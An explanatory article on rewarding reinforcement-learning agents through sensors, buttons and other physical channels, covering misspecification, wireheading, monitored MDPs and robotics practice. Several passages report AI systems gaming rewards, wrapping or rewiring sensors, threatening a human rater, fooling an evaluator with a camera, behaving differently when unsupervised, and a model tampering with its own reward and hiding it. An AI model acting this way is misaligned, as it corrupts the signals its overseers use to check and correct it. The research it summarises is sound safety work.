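# Rewarding AI through buttons, sensors and other physical channels

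## From an event in the world to a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. In a video game, the reward is usually the score, which a few lines of code can calculate. Outside games, the reward has to come from something in the world, such as a button that a person presses, a soil probe, a bank balance, or a key handed over when a job is done. This lets people set a goal without writing it down. For example, a gardener can look at a garden and press a button if it is well kept, so nobody needs to define a well-kept garden in code. But because the button is part of the world the agent acts in, the agent may find ways to get the reward that have nothing to do with the garden.

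### The loop

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward.

Take a robot that tends a greenhouse, a larger cousin of the household plant-watering robot that Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use for their experiments. Once an hour it gets a camera picture of the beds. It can water a bed, open a vent, refill its tank or wait. Then a number arrives. The robot's *policy* is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action, given what it has observed. Training aims at a policy with a high expected total of

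R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* estimates this total for each situation the robot might be in. Refilling the tank earns nothing by itself, but a robot with a full tank can expect more reward over the coming day than a robot with an empty one. The value function registers the difference, and that is how the robot can learn to refill.

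The discount factor also sets the *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the agent counts rewards when it chooses. With γ at 0.99 per hour, a reward a week away weighs about 18 percent as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.5 per hour, a reward one day away weighs less than a ten-millionth as much. Designers can also impose a hard cut-off, so that the robot counts only rewards received before six in the evening. Researchers call an agent with a short horizon myopic. The horizon matters for buttons because taking one over may require time and preparation, and a robot that counts nothing after six has no reason to start on a plan that would bring rewards only next month.

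The term "reinforcement learning agent" covers two quite different kinds of system. The first is a planner. It has a world model, a learned account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, which it uses to predict how much reward each course of action would bring, and it chooses the best. (AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such a planner with unlimited computing power, is the purest case.) If a robot of this kind learns of an easier source of reward, its plans change at once. The second is a policy, usually a neural network, trained by an algorithm that makes the actions that preceded high reward more probable after each batch of experience. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and after training the designers can unplug the probe and the robot will go on watering. It may have come to aim at moist soil, the keeper's approval or reward itself, or it may have no real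 aim.

Real systems often combine the two, for instance by planning towards whatever a learned value function rates highly. But the distinction is easy to lose in the literature. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal. This is a good definition, but it leaves open whether training produces such agents.

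### The links

Suppose the designers of the greenhouse want healthy plants and use moist soil as a sign of plant health. When water reaches a bed, a probe in the soil detects it, or a keeper feels the soil with a finger. If the soil is wet enough, the probe's switch closes or the keeper presses a button. A wire carries the pulse to a computer, which writes a 1 into a memory cell. The learning algorithm reads the cell and adjusts the policy. The whole physical chain is the *reward channel*. Its *referent* is what the designers want the reward to indicate, which here is healthy plants.

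Textbooks deliberately leave out most of this chain. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto assign the computation of reward to the environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily." They explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward defines the task, so it has to lie beyond the agent's power to change at will, however much the agent knows about how it works. This convention is fine for stating problems, but applying it to a real greenhouse assumes that the locks and wiring keep the agent from changing the reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that some physical device has to compute every reward, even one as abstract as a board-game score, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could get at the device.

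A channel can fail in two ways at any link between the event and the reward. In *misspecification*, the channel is intact but measures something other than what the designers want. In *reward tampering*, the agent changes the channel so that the reward no longer measures what it was set up to measure.

| Link | Misspecification | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | It sits in one bed and registers nothing about the others | The robot wraps it in a wet cloth |
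| Keeper | She judges from the doorway, where the leaves look green | The robot threatens her |
| Button | One press counts the same for one healthy bed as for forty | The robot presses it |
| Wire | The circuit averages all the probes, so a flooded bed makes up for a parched one | The robot connects a battery |
| Memory cell | It holds no number above 100, so better work earns nothing more | The robot writes 100 into it |
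| Learning algorithm | It counts one day's rewards, though seedlings need weeks | The robot edits the code that reads the cell |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a small test world for each kind of failure. One is a boat race with a misspecified reward. The agent steers a boat around a track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want laps, but even when the reward channel works correctly, an agent that steps back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much as one that races.

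In their tomato garden, the agent gets a reward for every tomato that *looks* watered, and each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. If the agent stands in the cell with the bucket, the bucket covers its head, so it sees every tomato as watered and collects the maximum reward while the plants dry out. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent should know that this isn't a clever solution, like switching on a sprinkler, since both make every tomato look watered to the agent.

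Nine years later Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into text versions of these worlds. In the tomato garden, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploiting the bucket, but it is weak evidence that the model was after the reward, because the visible score could have reached about 55 and the prompts explained neither the goal nor the reward. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, the supposed exploit, but earned only 9.43 visible points, less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by sailing proper laps.

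People also tamper with sensors, and their motive is clear. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024) describes a fraud on federal crop insurance that pays out when rainfall is lower than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, the conspirators covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collect the rain. The payout rule worked as its designers intended, but the rainfall records it relied on were false.

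The two failures are not always easy to tell apart. Krakovna's *Specification gaming* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The camera was intact, which suggests misspecification, since the designers rewarded a convincing picture. But the robot also obstructed the evaluator's view, which is close to putting a bucket over someone else's head. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether the agent has inappropriately influenced the reward process itself. They also distinguish interference with the information that reaches the reward function (the wet cloth) from interference with the function or the feedback that trains it (the edited code, the threatened keeper). These problems need different defences.

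### The rats

The common name for tampering, *wireheading*, goes back to an experiment on rats. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that rats kept returning to the part of the apparatus where they had received a mild current through an electrode in the brain. They then trained rats to press a lever for the current, and published the work in 1954. In later experiments rats pressed several thousand times an hour, and some starved when they had to choose between food and stimulation in a short daily session. The effect depended on where the electrode was placed. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes further forward slowed down after four to eight hours. Science fiction writers later called people with such implants "wireheads", and AI researchers borrowed the word.

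Everitt and colleagues count the rats as a real case of tampering with a reward function. But the rats didn't install the electrodes, so the case shows how a learner uses a shortcut that somebody else built, not whether it would build one itself. A language model has come closer to building one, though rarely. After Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in milder ways, the model tampered with its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials.

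### Who gives the reward, and whether the agent sees it

Two questions sort most reward channels. Does a person decide when the agent gets a reward? And does the agent see the reward arrive?

| Channel | Does a person decide? | Does the agent see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper presses a button beside the robot | Yes | Yes |
| Unattended probe, wired to the robot | No | Yes |
| Probe whose readings the keeper checks each evening before releasing the reward | Yes, but she starts from the probe's reading | It sees the reading but not her decision |
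| Audit at the end of the season | Yes | Not while it works |

(An unattended probe can also report only to the training computer, in which case both answers are no.)

A person in the reward channel can notice a wet cloth. The Colorado gauges were unattended, and the scheme ran for about a year. But including a person also adds another point of attack. Amodei and colleagues find wireheading particularly worrying when a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

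The second question needs more care because an agent can earn a reward that it never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who walks away. The agent stops observing rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same ones. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, by contrast, the reward itself depends on whether the supervisor is present. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when the supervisor is present and none when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that maximises its reward takes the shortcut whenever it is alone. A designer who wants the reward to stay the same when the supervisor leaves can easily build an environment like this by mistake.

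Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested how learners handle rewards they cannot see. Their simulated robot looked after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It saw these rewards only on steps when it requested monitoring, and it lost 0.2 for each request. A sensible strategy is to request monitoring while learning and then stop. The learner that treated every unseen reward as zero requested monitoring at every step. A learner that discarded the steps without visible reward learned to request monitoring whenever it watered. The most successful learner trained a model to predict the missing rewards and soon stopped requesting monitoring. Hiding the reward can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how the learner treats the missing rewards. However, the monitor in these experiments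 showed either the true reward or nothing, whereas a robot with a wet cloth has a channel that shows it something false.

A late audit also makes it harder for the robot to learn which of its actions earned the reward. An auditor who comes in October has to reward something the robot did in May. *Credit assignment* is the part of learning that decides which earlier events or thoughts a reward should strengthen, including how much of the credit goes to the button when one is visible. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of an owner who comes home to a mess and says "bad dog", leaving the dog to work out which of the day's actions the scolding was for. In experiments that followed Olds and Milner's, even a one-second delay between the lever press and the current could make rats press less.

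### Five positions, three questions

David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from *grounded* rewards, which come from measured consequences in the environment rather than a person's prior judgement of an action. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, because no observation can refute the idea that people wanted the reward to be sent. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes describes an agent that wants a person to press a physical button, so people can get it to work in exchange for presses as long as they can guard the button. Another proposal seals the agent and its operator in a room and has the agent count no reward after the door opens. A final proposal has the agent treat the reward signal as evidence about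 a goal it does not fully know, so a forged signal has no value to it.

Do trained agents learn to pursue the reward number, the button press or the healthy plants? Can anyone prevent an agent from interfering with the reward channel when doing so would increase its reward? Can whoever gives the reward tell a good result from one that only looks good?

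## Which goals can be stated in actions and observations

A *perceptible reward* is one that an agent can calculate from its log of actions and observations. A button press that the greenhouse robot sees is perceptible, and so is a rule such as "one point for every hour in which the camera picture is mostly green". The robot can also tell from its log whether the probe's switch closed at noon, but it may not be able to tell whether the roots are healthy, because the log may hold nothing about roots.

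Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a reward that depends only on actions and observations, but many goals can't be stated that way. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. Alice wants that person to be saved, though she will probably never observe the result.

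The obvious way to allow for such goals is to attach rewards to states of the world. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the world is always in one of several hidden states. Each action leads, with fixed probabilities, to a new state and an observation. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent may never learn. This covers Alice's case, but it also covers goals that no agent could learn to pursue.

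### A reward that no experience can reveal

In Kosoy's example, the starting state is worth half a point, a good state is worth 1 and a bad state is worth 0. The agent has two actions, left and right. Under one hypothesis, left always leads to the good state and right to the bad one. Under the other, the reverse is true. The best action depends on which hypothesis is true, but the agent can't find out, because it gets the same observation at every step whatever it does. It can explore safely, since it can move from the bad state to the good one at any step, but exploring can't show it which action is better.

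If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns half a point per step on average, which totals 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that knew the truth from the start would earn half a point on the first step and 1 point on every later step, which totals 99.5. The shortfall of 49.5 is the agent's *regret*. In a learnable problem, regret per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens, but here it stays at about half a point.

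*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of loss. Suppose the agent cannot distinguish two states, which have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the wrong action causes a loss of Δ₁ in the first and Δ₂ in the second. Its smallest possible expected loss is the lesser of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂. In Kosoy's example, both products are one half.

Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's best estimate of it makes the reward perceptible, since the estimate depends only on the record, but it hides the failure instead of fixing it. Kosoy shows that every policy has the same expected total as before. In the example, the estimate is one half forever, so even the agent that knows which action is right gets a total of 50, and the measured regret is zero. By this measure the agent has nothing left to learn, though it may be taking the worst possible action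 at every step.

Kosoy says the problem arises because the two states have different rewards but no observable difference. Alice's goal is different because somebody can check whether a person in Africa is alive.

### States defined by what would happen

Kosoy fixes this by defining states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* is a complete set of predictions that gives the probability of each observation for every action, at the next step and at every step after it. Two greenhouses count as one instrumental state if they would respond to every course of action with the same observations, with the same probabilities, however much they differ otherwise. The good and bad states in the unlearnable example become one state, so they must receive the same reward.

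An *instrumental reward function* gives each instrumental state a number, subject to two conditions. It has to be *affine*, which means that a mixture of states gets the matching mixture of rewards:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

Here μ and ν are instrumental states and p is the probability of μ. Part of this condition is the ordinary rule for expected values. If a coin toss decides between a greenhouse worth 1 and one worth 0, the prospect is worth one half. But the condition also excludes some goals, because different mixtures can produce the same instrumental state.

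For example, suppose the robot has two beds, each wet or dry, and only one test strip. In one greenhouse, a coin toss decided whether both beds are wet or both are dry. In another, a coin toss decided which one of the two beds is wet. Whichever bed the robot tests, the strip comes out wet half the time in both greenhouses, so they are the same instrumental state. A reward of 1 for beds that match would be worth 1 in the first greenhouse and 0 in the second. The affine condition rules out this reward because it depends on a difference the robot cannot detect. A reward equal to the number of wet beds satisfies the condition, since it averages 1 in both greenhouses.

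The reward also has to be *continuous*, which roughly means that differences in the far future can change it only slightly. A reward of one point if an agave ever flowers is not continuous, because flowering after ten thousand years earns 1 and never flowering earns 0, even though the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. The reward becomes continuous if the agave has to flower within ten years.

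### Every testable reward has a test

Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that a reward meets these conditions if and only if an agent could estimate it by experiment. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a rule that scores each possible record within fixed limits.

By the theorem, every such experiment defines an instrumental reward, where the reward of a state is the average score the experiment would produce if the agent started in that state. Conversely, every instrumental reward with values between 0 and 1 has an experiment whose average score equals the reward, so the experiment gives an *unbiased* estimate of it.

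To estimate the number of wet beds with one test strip, the robot tosses a coin to choose a bed, tests it, and writes down 2 if the strip is wet and 0 if it is dry. If exactly one bed is wet, it writes 2 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages to the correct answer of 1. Every estimate is wrong in that case, so being unbiased is a fairly weak requirement. But no procedure with one strip gives even an unbiased estimate of whether the beds match. With two strips the robot could test both beds, and matching beds would then be a legitimate goal. So the goals a designer can state in actions and observations depend partly on the agent's instruments.

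The experiment estimates what the reward was when the experiment began, and it may destroy the thing it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal and mechanical arms, which it controls from outside with levers. Opening a shutter lets Clippy see the metal, but also makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have shaped. Clippy can practise with the levers and occasionally open the shutter to check the results, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to get any paperclips.

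Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past record as well as the present state, such as a point for putting a plant back where it stood in May. An agent that loses its record may never be able to estimate such a reward again. She is more interested in rewards that depend only on the present state, because if history-dependent rewards are allowed, any behaviour is optimal for some reward, and we learn nothing about an agent by calling it goal-directed.

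### What a weighing is worth

An agent can see everything in front of it and still not see its reward. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot sorts solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier, though it can find out by experiment.

Kosoy gives no numbers, so suppose there are 100 balls of equal size, with a point for each ball in the correct bin. The robot thinks gold and silver are equally likely to be the heavier metal. Without a weighing, each ball has an even chance of being in the correct bin, so the robot expects 50 points however it sorts them. If it gives up 3 points to weigh a gold ball against a silver one, it will know how to sort all 100, so it expects 100 − 3 = 97 points.

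The weighing is worth up to 50 points to this robot, which equals the loss without it according to the formula for two indistinguishable states. A robot that already assigns 90 percent probability to gold being heavier would expect 90 points without weighing, so it should give up at most 10 points to weigh. At 97 percent, it should be indifferent between giving up 3 points to weigh and sorting without weighing, and above that it should not weigh.

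If the scale is unreliable and each weighing is right nine times in ten, the evenly divided robot can expect 87 points from a single weighing. The majority result of three weighings is right 97.2 percent of the time, which raises the expected total to 88.2 points after deducting points for the weighings. Five weighings bring it down to about 84. So even when a reward is testable, testing it thoroughly may lower the expected total.

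### When learning is guaranteed

For problems like the balls, where the agent sees the whole state but doesn't know what it means for the reward, Kosoy proves a limit on regret. The proof assumes that the expected length of the reward experiments stays below some fixed bound, and that the set of reward functions the agent might face is simple enough in a technical sense. It also assumes there are no *traps*, meaning mistakes that permanently lower the reward the agent can get.

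Under these conditions, regret per step shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ as the discount factor γ approaches 1. When rewards are perceptible, it shrinks as the square root. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret per step at γ = 0.999 is 0.1 for an agent that has to test for its reward and about 0.03 for one that can perceive it. At γ = 0.999999, the figures are 0.01 and 0.001. An agent that has to test for its reward can still learn, but it needs a much longer horizon to come as close to the best possible performance.

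The no-traps condition is a serious restriction for physical robots, since destruction is a trap. Rewarding an agent for what happens after its destruction is a further problem. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save its client from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body, which may well be the right thing to do. But once the robot is destroyed, it can't observe whether the client escapes or dies. If the formalism represents destruction as a blank observation that repeats forever, both outcomes are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the client over one that fails.

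Kosoy considers some possible solutions. The designers could model the destroyed robot as a kind of ghost, which still receives observations but can no longer affect anything. The two outcomes would then differ, but she calls this construct very fragile. The designers could instead allow unobservable rewards, but they would lose the guarantee of learning. She finds it more promising to use an external adviser who steers the agent past the traps the adviser knows about, and whose advice can also carry information about what is worth dying for. In 2019 she left the proof for future work.

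### Rewards behind a monitor

In Kosoy's framework, the agent may have to run a long experiment to estimate the reward. In many practical cases, a way to check the reward already exists, such as a keeper the robot can call or a sensor it can switch on. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this situation. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the reinforcement learning loop, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version joins two of these processes, called the environment and the monitor. The environment generates a reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or gets a blank.

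The monitor has its own states, such as whether a sensor is on or where the keeper is, and its own rewards, which are often negative because monitoring uses resources. The agent must maximise the total of both kinds of reward, including environment rewards it never sees.

Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. A designer could treat this as delayed reward, where the owner comes home to a wet floor and scolds the robot. But if the floor dries first, the owner won't scold it, and the robot may learn to spill water wherever nobody will notice. Keeping the monitor separate from the environment lets the robot learn the penalty for a spill while the owner is watching and apply it when the owner is away.

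Parisi and colleagues tested five learning methods, including simpler versions of the three used for the plant-watering robot, on a three-by-three grid with a goal worth 1 point, some penalty cells worth −10, and a deduction of 0.2 for each monitored step. The agent that treated missing rewards as zeros crossed the penalty cells unmonitored, then turned monitoring on at the goal, where it could see a positive reward. The agent that replaced missing rewards with the average it had seen for the same cell and action took the safe route. Only this method found the best policy in a harder version, where the agent had to press a button in the grid to switch the monitor on or off.

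They also prove that this method eventually finds the best policy in any finite problem that meets three conditions. Every situation must be reachable from every other, which excludes traps, as in Kosoy's bound. The agent must be able to see every environment reward under some setting of the monitor. And the monitor must be truthful, showing either the real reward or a blank.

### Deciding when to look

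A guarantee of eventual success doesn't specify how the agent should decide when to give up points to observe its reward. Many exploration methods are optimistic. The agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards are hidden. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first gives up points to press a button. The optimistic agent takes the small coin every time, because it never sees the reward and so never lowers its estimate, while pressing the button seems only to lose points.

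Their solution is to have the agent occasionally seek out the situation and action it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects there. The agent does this less often as it gains experience. If every reward is visible under some condition, the agent is certain to find the best policy eventually.

When some rewards are never visible, the agent faces the same problem as in Kosoy's unlearnable example. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* proposes an agent that tries hard to see each reward and assumes the worst about any it never sees. Given a choice between gold bars and a path that leads to either a treasure chest or a snake but never shows which, it takes the gold bars. This may be a mistake, but it is the policy that does best in the worst case. The method beat the corridor paper's exploration strategy on 43 of 48 test problems and tied on the other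 five. The paper also gives the first bound on how long learning takes in monitored problems. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing a reward that is visible at all, so a sensor that works a tenth as often may mean ten times as many mistakes before the agent has learned.

An agent can also guess the missing rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling, whose plant-watering robot learned to stop requesting monitoring, also tested it in a room where it could see rewards only in the left half. Formally, the robot cannot learn whether watering plants on the right is good or bad, because its experience is consistent with both. In practice, it watered the plants on both sides almost equally well, because its neural network had learned to recognize dry plants, which look much the same on either side.

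The robot was less successful with cacti. The experimenters put four of them in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point each time it watered one but never saw the loss. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. Its earlier success therefore depended on a guess that happened to be right, and it had no way to tell from experience which guesses were right.

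In a third room, the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti on the left, and there were unfamiliar plants on the right. It watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode on average, more than it watered the ordinary plants on the monitored side, though this varied a lot between runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the network treated this kind as a "super-plant", because its numerical code was the exact opposite of a cactus's.

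They then trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and had the robot plan for the more pessimistic ones. In the most cautious version, the robot drew ten models at a time and planned for the one that gave it the worst result. This cut its watering of the "super-plant" to about a fifth, and it watered ordinary plants somewhat more. This kind of caution seems useful when the models disagree about an unfamiliar case, but it won't help if they all make the same wrong guess.

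### A test is not a safe test

None of these results shows that the agent won't tamper with the test. Suppose the experiment is "read the soil probe". By Theorem 1, this defines a valid instrumental reward, and the experiment estimates it without bias. But that reward is the expected reading of the probe. A greenhouse with a wet cloth around the probe therefore has a high reward, and the robot that wraps the probe has achieved its formal goal.

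Monitored Markov decision processes give some protection, because the environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor. A robot that smashes the sensor gets blank readings, and it gains nothing if it has learned to fill them in correctly. But the guarantee applies only to truthful monitors, and even a harmless-looking distortion can break it. Parisi and colleagues point out that clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, a common practice, can make a bad route look as good as the best one. A forged reading is worse, because the agent may be able to choose its value.

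A designer can write a more demanding experiment, such as "remove anything wrapped around the probe, take readings in three places, then average them". This defines a different reward. A wet cloth no longer raises it, but the robot may still be able to raise it by wetting only those three places in the bed. More checks would rule out more of these tricks, as long as some available check can detect each one. But if the robot could alter the greenhouse so thoroughly that every possible experiment came out as it would with healthy plants, the altered greenhouse and the healthy one would be the same instrumental state. No instrumental reward could then be higher for the healthy one.

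## The case for rewards taken from measured outcomes

Measured outcomes have a large advantage over a person's opinion of the agent's actions, because they can show that the person was wrong. An agent can still forge a reading, as the robot with the wet cloth does.

Suppose the greenhouse keeper watches the robot and scores everything it does. She believes tomatoes need water every day, so she marks the robot down whenever it skips a day. If the plants would do better with a deep soak every third day, the robot will never find out, because her scores train it to water daily before any tomatoes ripen. If the reward is instead the weight of ripe fruit, the robot can discover the better schedule, and the keeper can learn it from the robot.

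This is the main argument about reward in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint of a book chapter. They call scores like the keeper's *prejudgement* and argue that relying on it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

That ceiling may be higher than it sounds. People can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have thought of, just as they can follow a proof they couldn't have found. Silver and Sutton also write that agents trained on human judgement "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which seems too strong.

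Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof, which won a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But both systems learned from exact measures of success. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas a fitness tracker may count any rhythmic jolt as a step. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

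Sensors also have practical advantages. A soil probe works all night and measures the same way at any hour, and a robot can't change its readings through flattery or threats. A pressure sensor in the fingers would have given no reward to the simulated gripper that fooled an evaluator by hovering in front of the camera.

### Signals, and a user who adjusts them

Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, error rates, crop yields, energy consumption and "likes". An agent that tries to slow global warming could get its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert's approval of the recipe isn't grounded in this way, because the expert judges the cake before anyone has eaten it.

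No single signal covers everything a user might want, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" outlines a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that combines signals from the environment. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts how those signals are combined. A neural network could combine them, taking the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and producing a single number as the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps.

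They give no formula, so take a simple one that leaves out heart rate and gives one point per thousand steps and one point per hour of sleep. The agent considers two daily routines:

| Routine | Reward at first | Reward after the user complains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 steps, 6 hours of sleep | 12 + 6 = 18 | 12 + 18 = 30 |
| 8,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 24 = 32 |

At first the agent recommends the harder routine. The user reports feeling exhausted, the upper level raises the reward for sleep to three points an hour, and the agent switches to the gentler routine. The user doesn't have to judge either routine in advance, and one complaint changes all the agent's later advice. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data can support a lot of autonomous learning in this way.

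Silver and Sutton are both now building companies around learning from experience. Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

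### Sensors on doors and valves

Roboticists have built physical reward channels for years, often by fixing a sensor to the object the robot has to move. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), robot arms learned to pull open a door that had a motion sensor attached to its back. The reward rose as the arm's hook approached the handle, and then as the door opened. Two arms that pooled their experience learned the task in about 2.5 hours, while a single arm needed well over four. After training, the two arms opened the door in all 20 trials.

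The reward for approaching the handle mattered because an arm that moves at random away from the handle never opens the door, and so never learns that opening it is rewarded. A reward given only for an open door would have been easier to build but much harder to learn from.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes a three-fingered robot hand that learned to turn a valve resembling a tap. The reward was calculated from the valve's exact position, measured by a motor attached to it, but the hand's policy saw only camera images. Learning took 20 hours. When the researchers also gave the policy the valve's position, it took three. A precise measurement can therefore supply the reward for an agent that never sees it, although the agent must then learn to work out the position from images.

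In the same work, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, with a motion capture system measuring its forward speed. Rewarding speed alone wasn't enough, so the researchers also had to penalise the robot for pitching too far and for extending its front legs under its body, the most common causes of failures that required someone to reset it.

Putting sensors on everything is impractical, and for many tasks it isn't clear which sensor would work. A motion sensor can detect that a door is open, but no simple device can detect that a shirt is neatly folded. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of practical experience, concludes that scoring a robot's work in the real world can be a hard perception problem in itself.

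### Cameras that recognise success

One alternative is to train a neural network to recognise success in camera images. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) tried this on a door, replacing the handle's motion sensor in the reward with a network's output. The network gave its full reward when a robot opened the door, although its training images included no robot arms.

By 2024 this approach could train robots for delicate assembly work. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) spent around five minutes steering a robot by hand to collect about 200 images of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, then trained a classifier on them. The robot then practised, earning a reward only when the classifier detected success. A person could take over the controls when the robot got stuck,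 but the reward still came from the classifier.

The trained robots succeeded in every evaluation trial on every task, most of them after one to 2.5 hours of practice. Robots trained to imitate people, with the same amount of human data, succeeded about half the time on average. A few of the tasks show how much the difference varied:

| Task | Practice time | Success rate with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, reward |
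| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The robots that learned by practice, with a reward for the outcome, worked faster and more reliably than those that learned by copying people, which supports part of Silver and Sutton's case. But this result doesn't test their claim about prejudgement, because none of the comparison robots learned from an expert who rated each movement.

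The classifier is also less reliable than a proof checker. It generally got more than 95 percent of test images right, but by Luo and colleagues' figures it has to judge about 120 images in a ten-second attempt. If it mistook one image of an unfinished task in a hundred for success, and its mistakes were independent, about 70 percent of failed ten-second attempts would earn a reward at some point. Real mistakes tend to cluster around particular views, so the actual figure could be much lower, but a learner can return to a view that was wrongly rewarded. When Luo and colleagues find such errors, they collect extra examples and train the classifier on them.

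*HACTS* (2025) uses nearly the same recipe, down to the numbers of images, for a robot that closes a rubbish bin.

### People who mark the result

For harder tasks, people again help determine the reward. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose robot model at Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their system bases the reward on a label that marks the outcome of each attempt. A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action leaves the robot closer to success than the network predicted, the system marks that action as an improvement in the training data, and the robot's model learns to produce actions marked this way.

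On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

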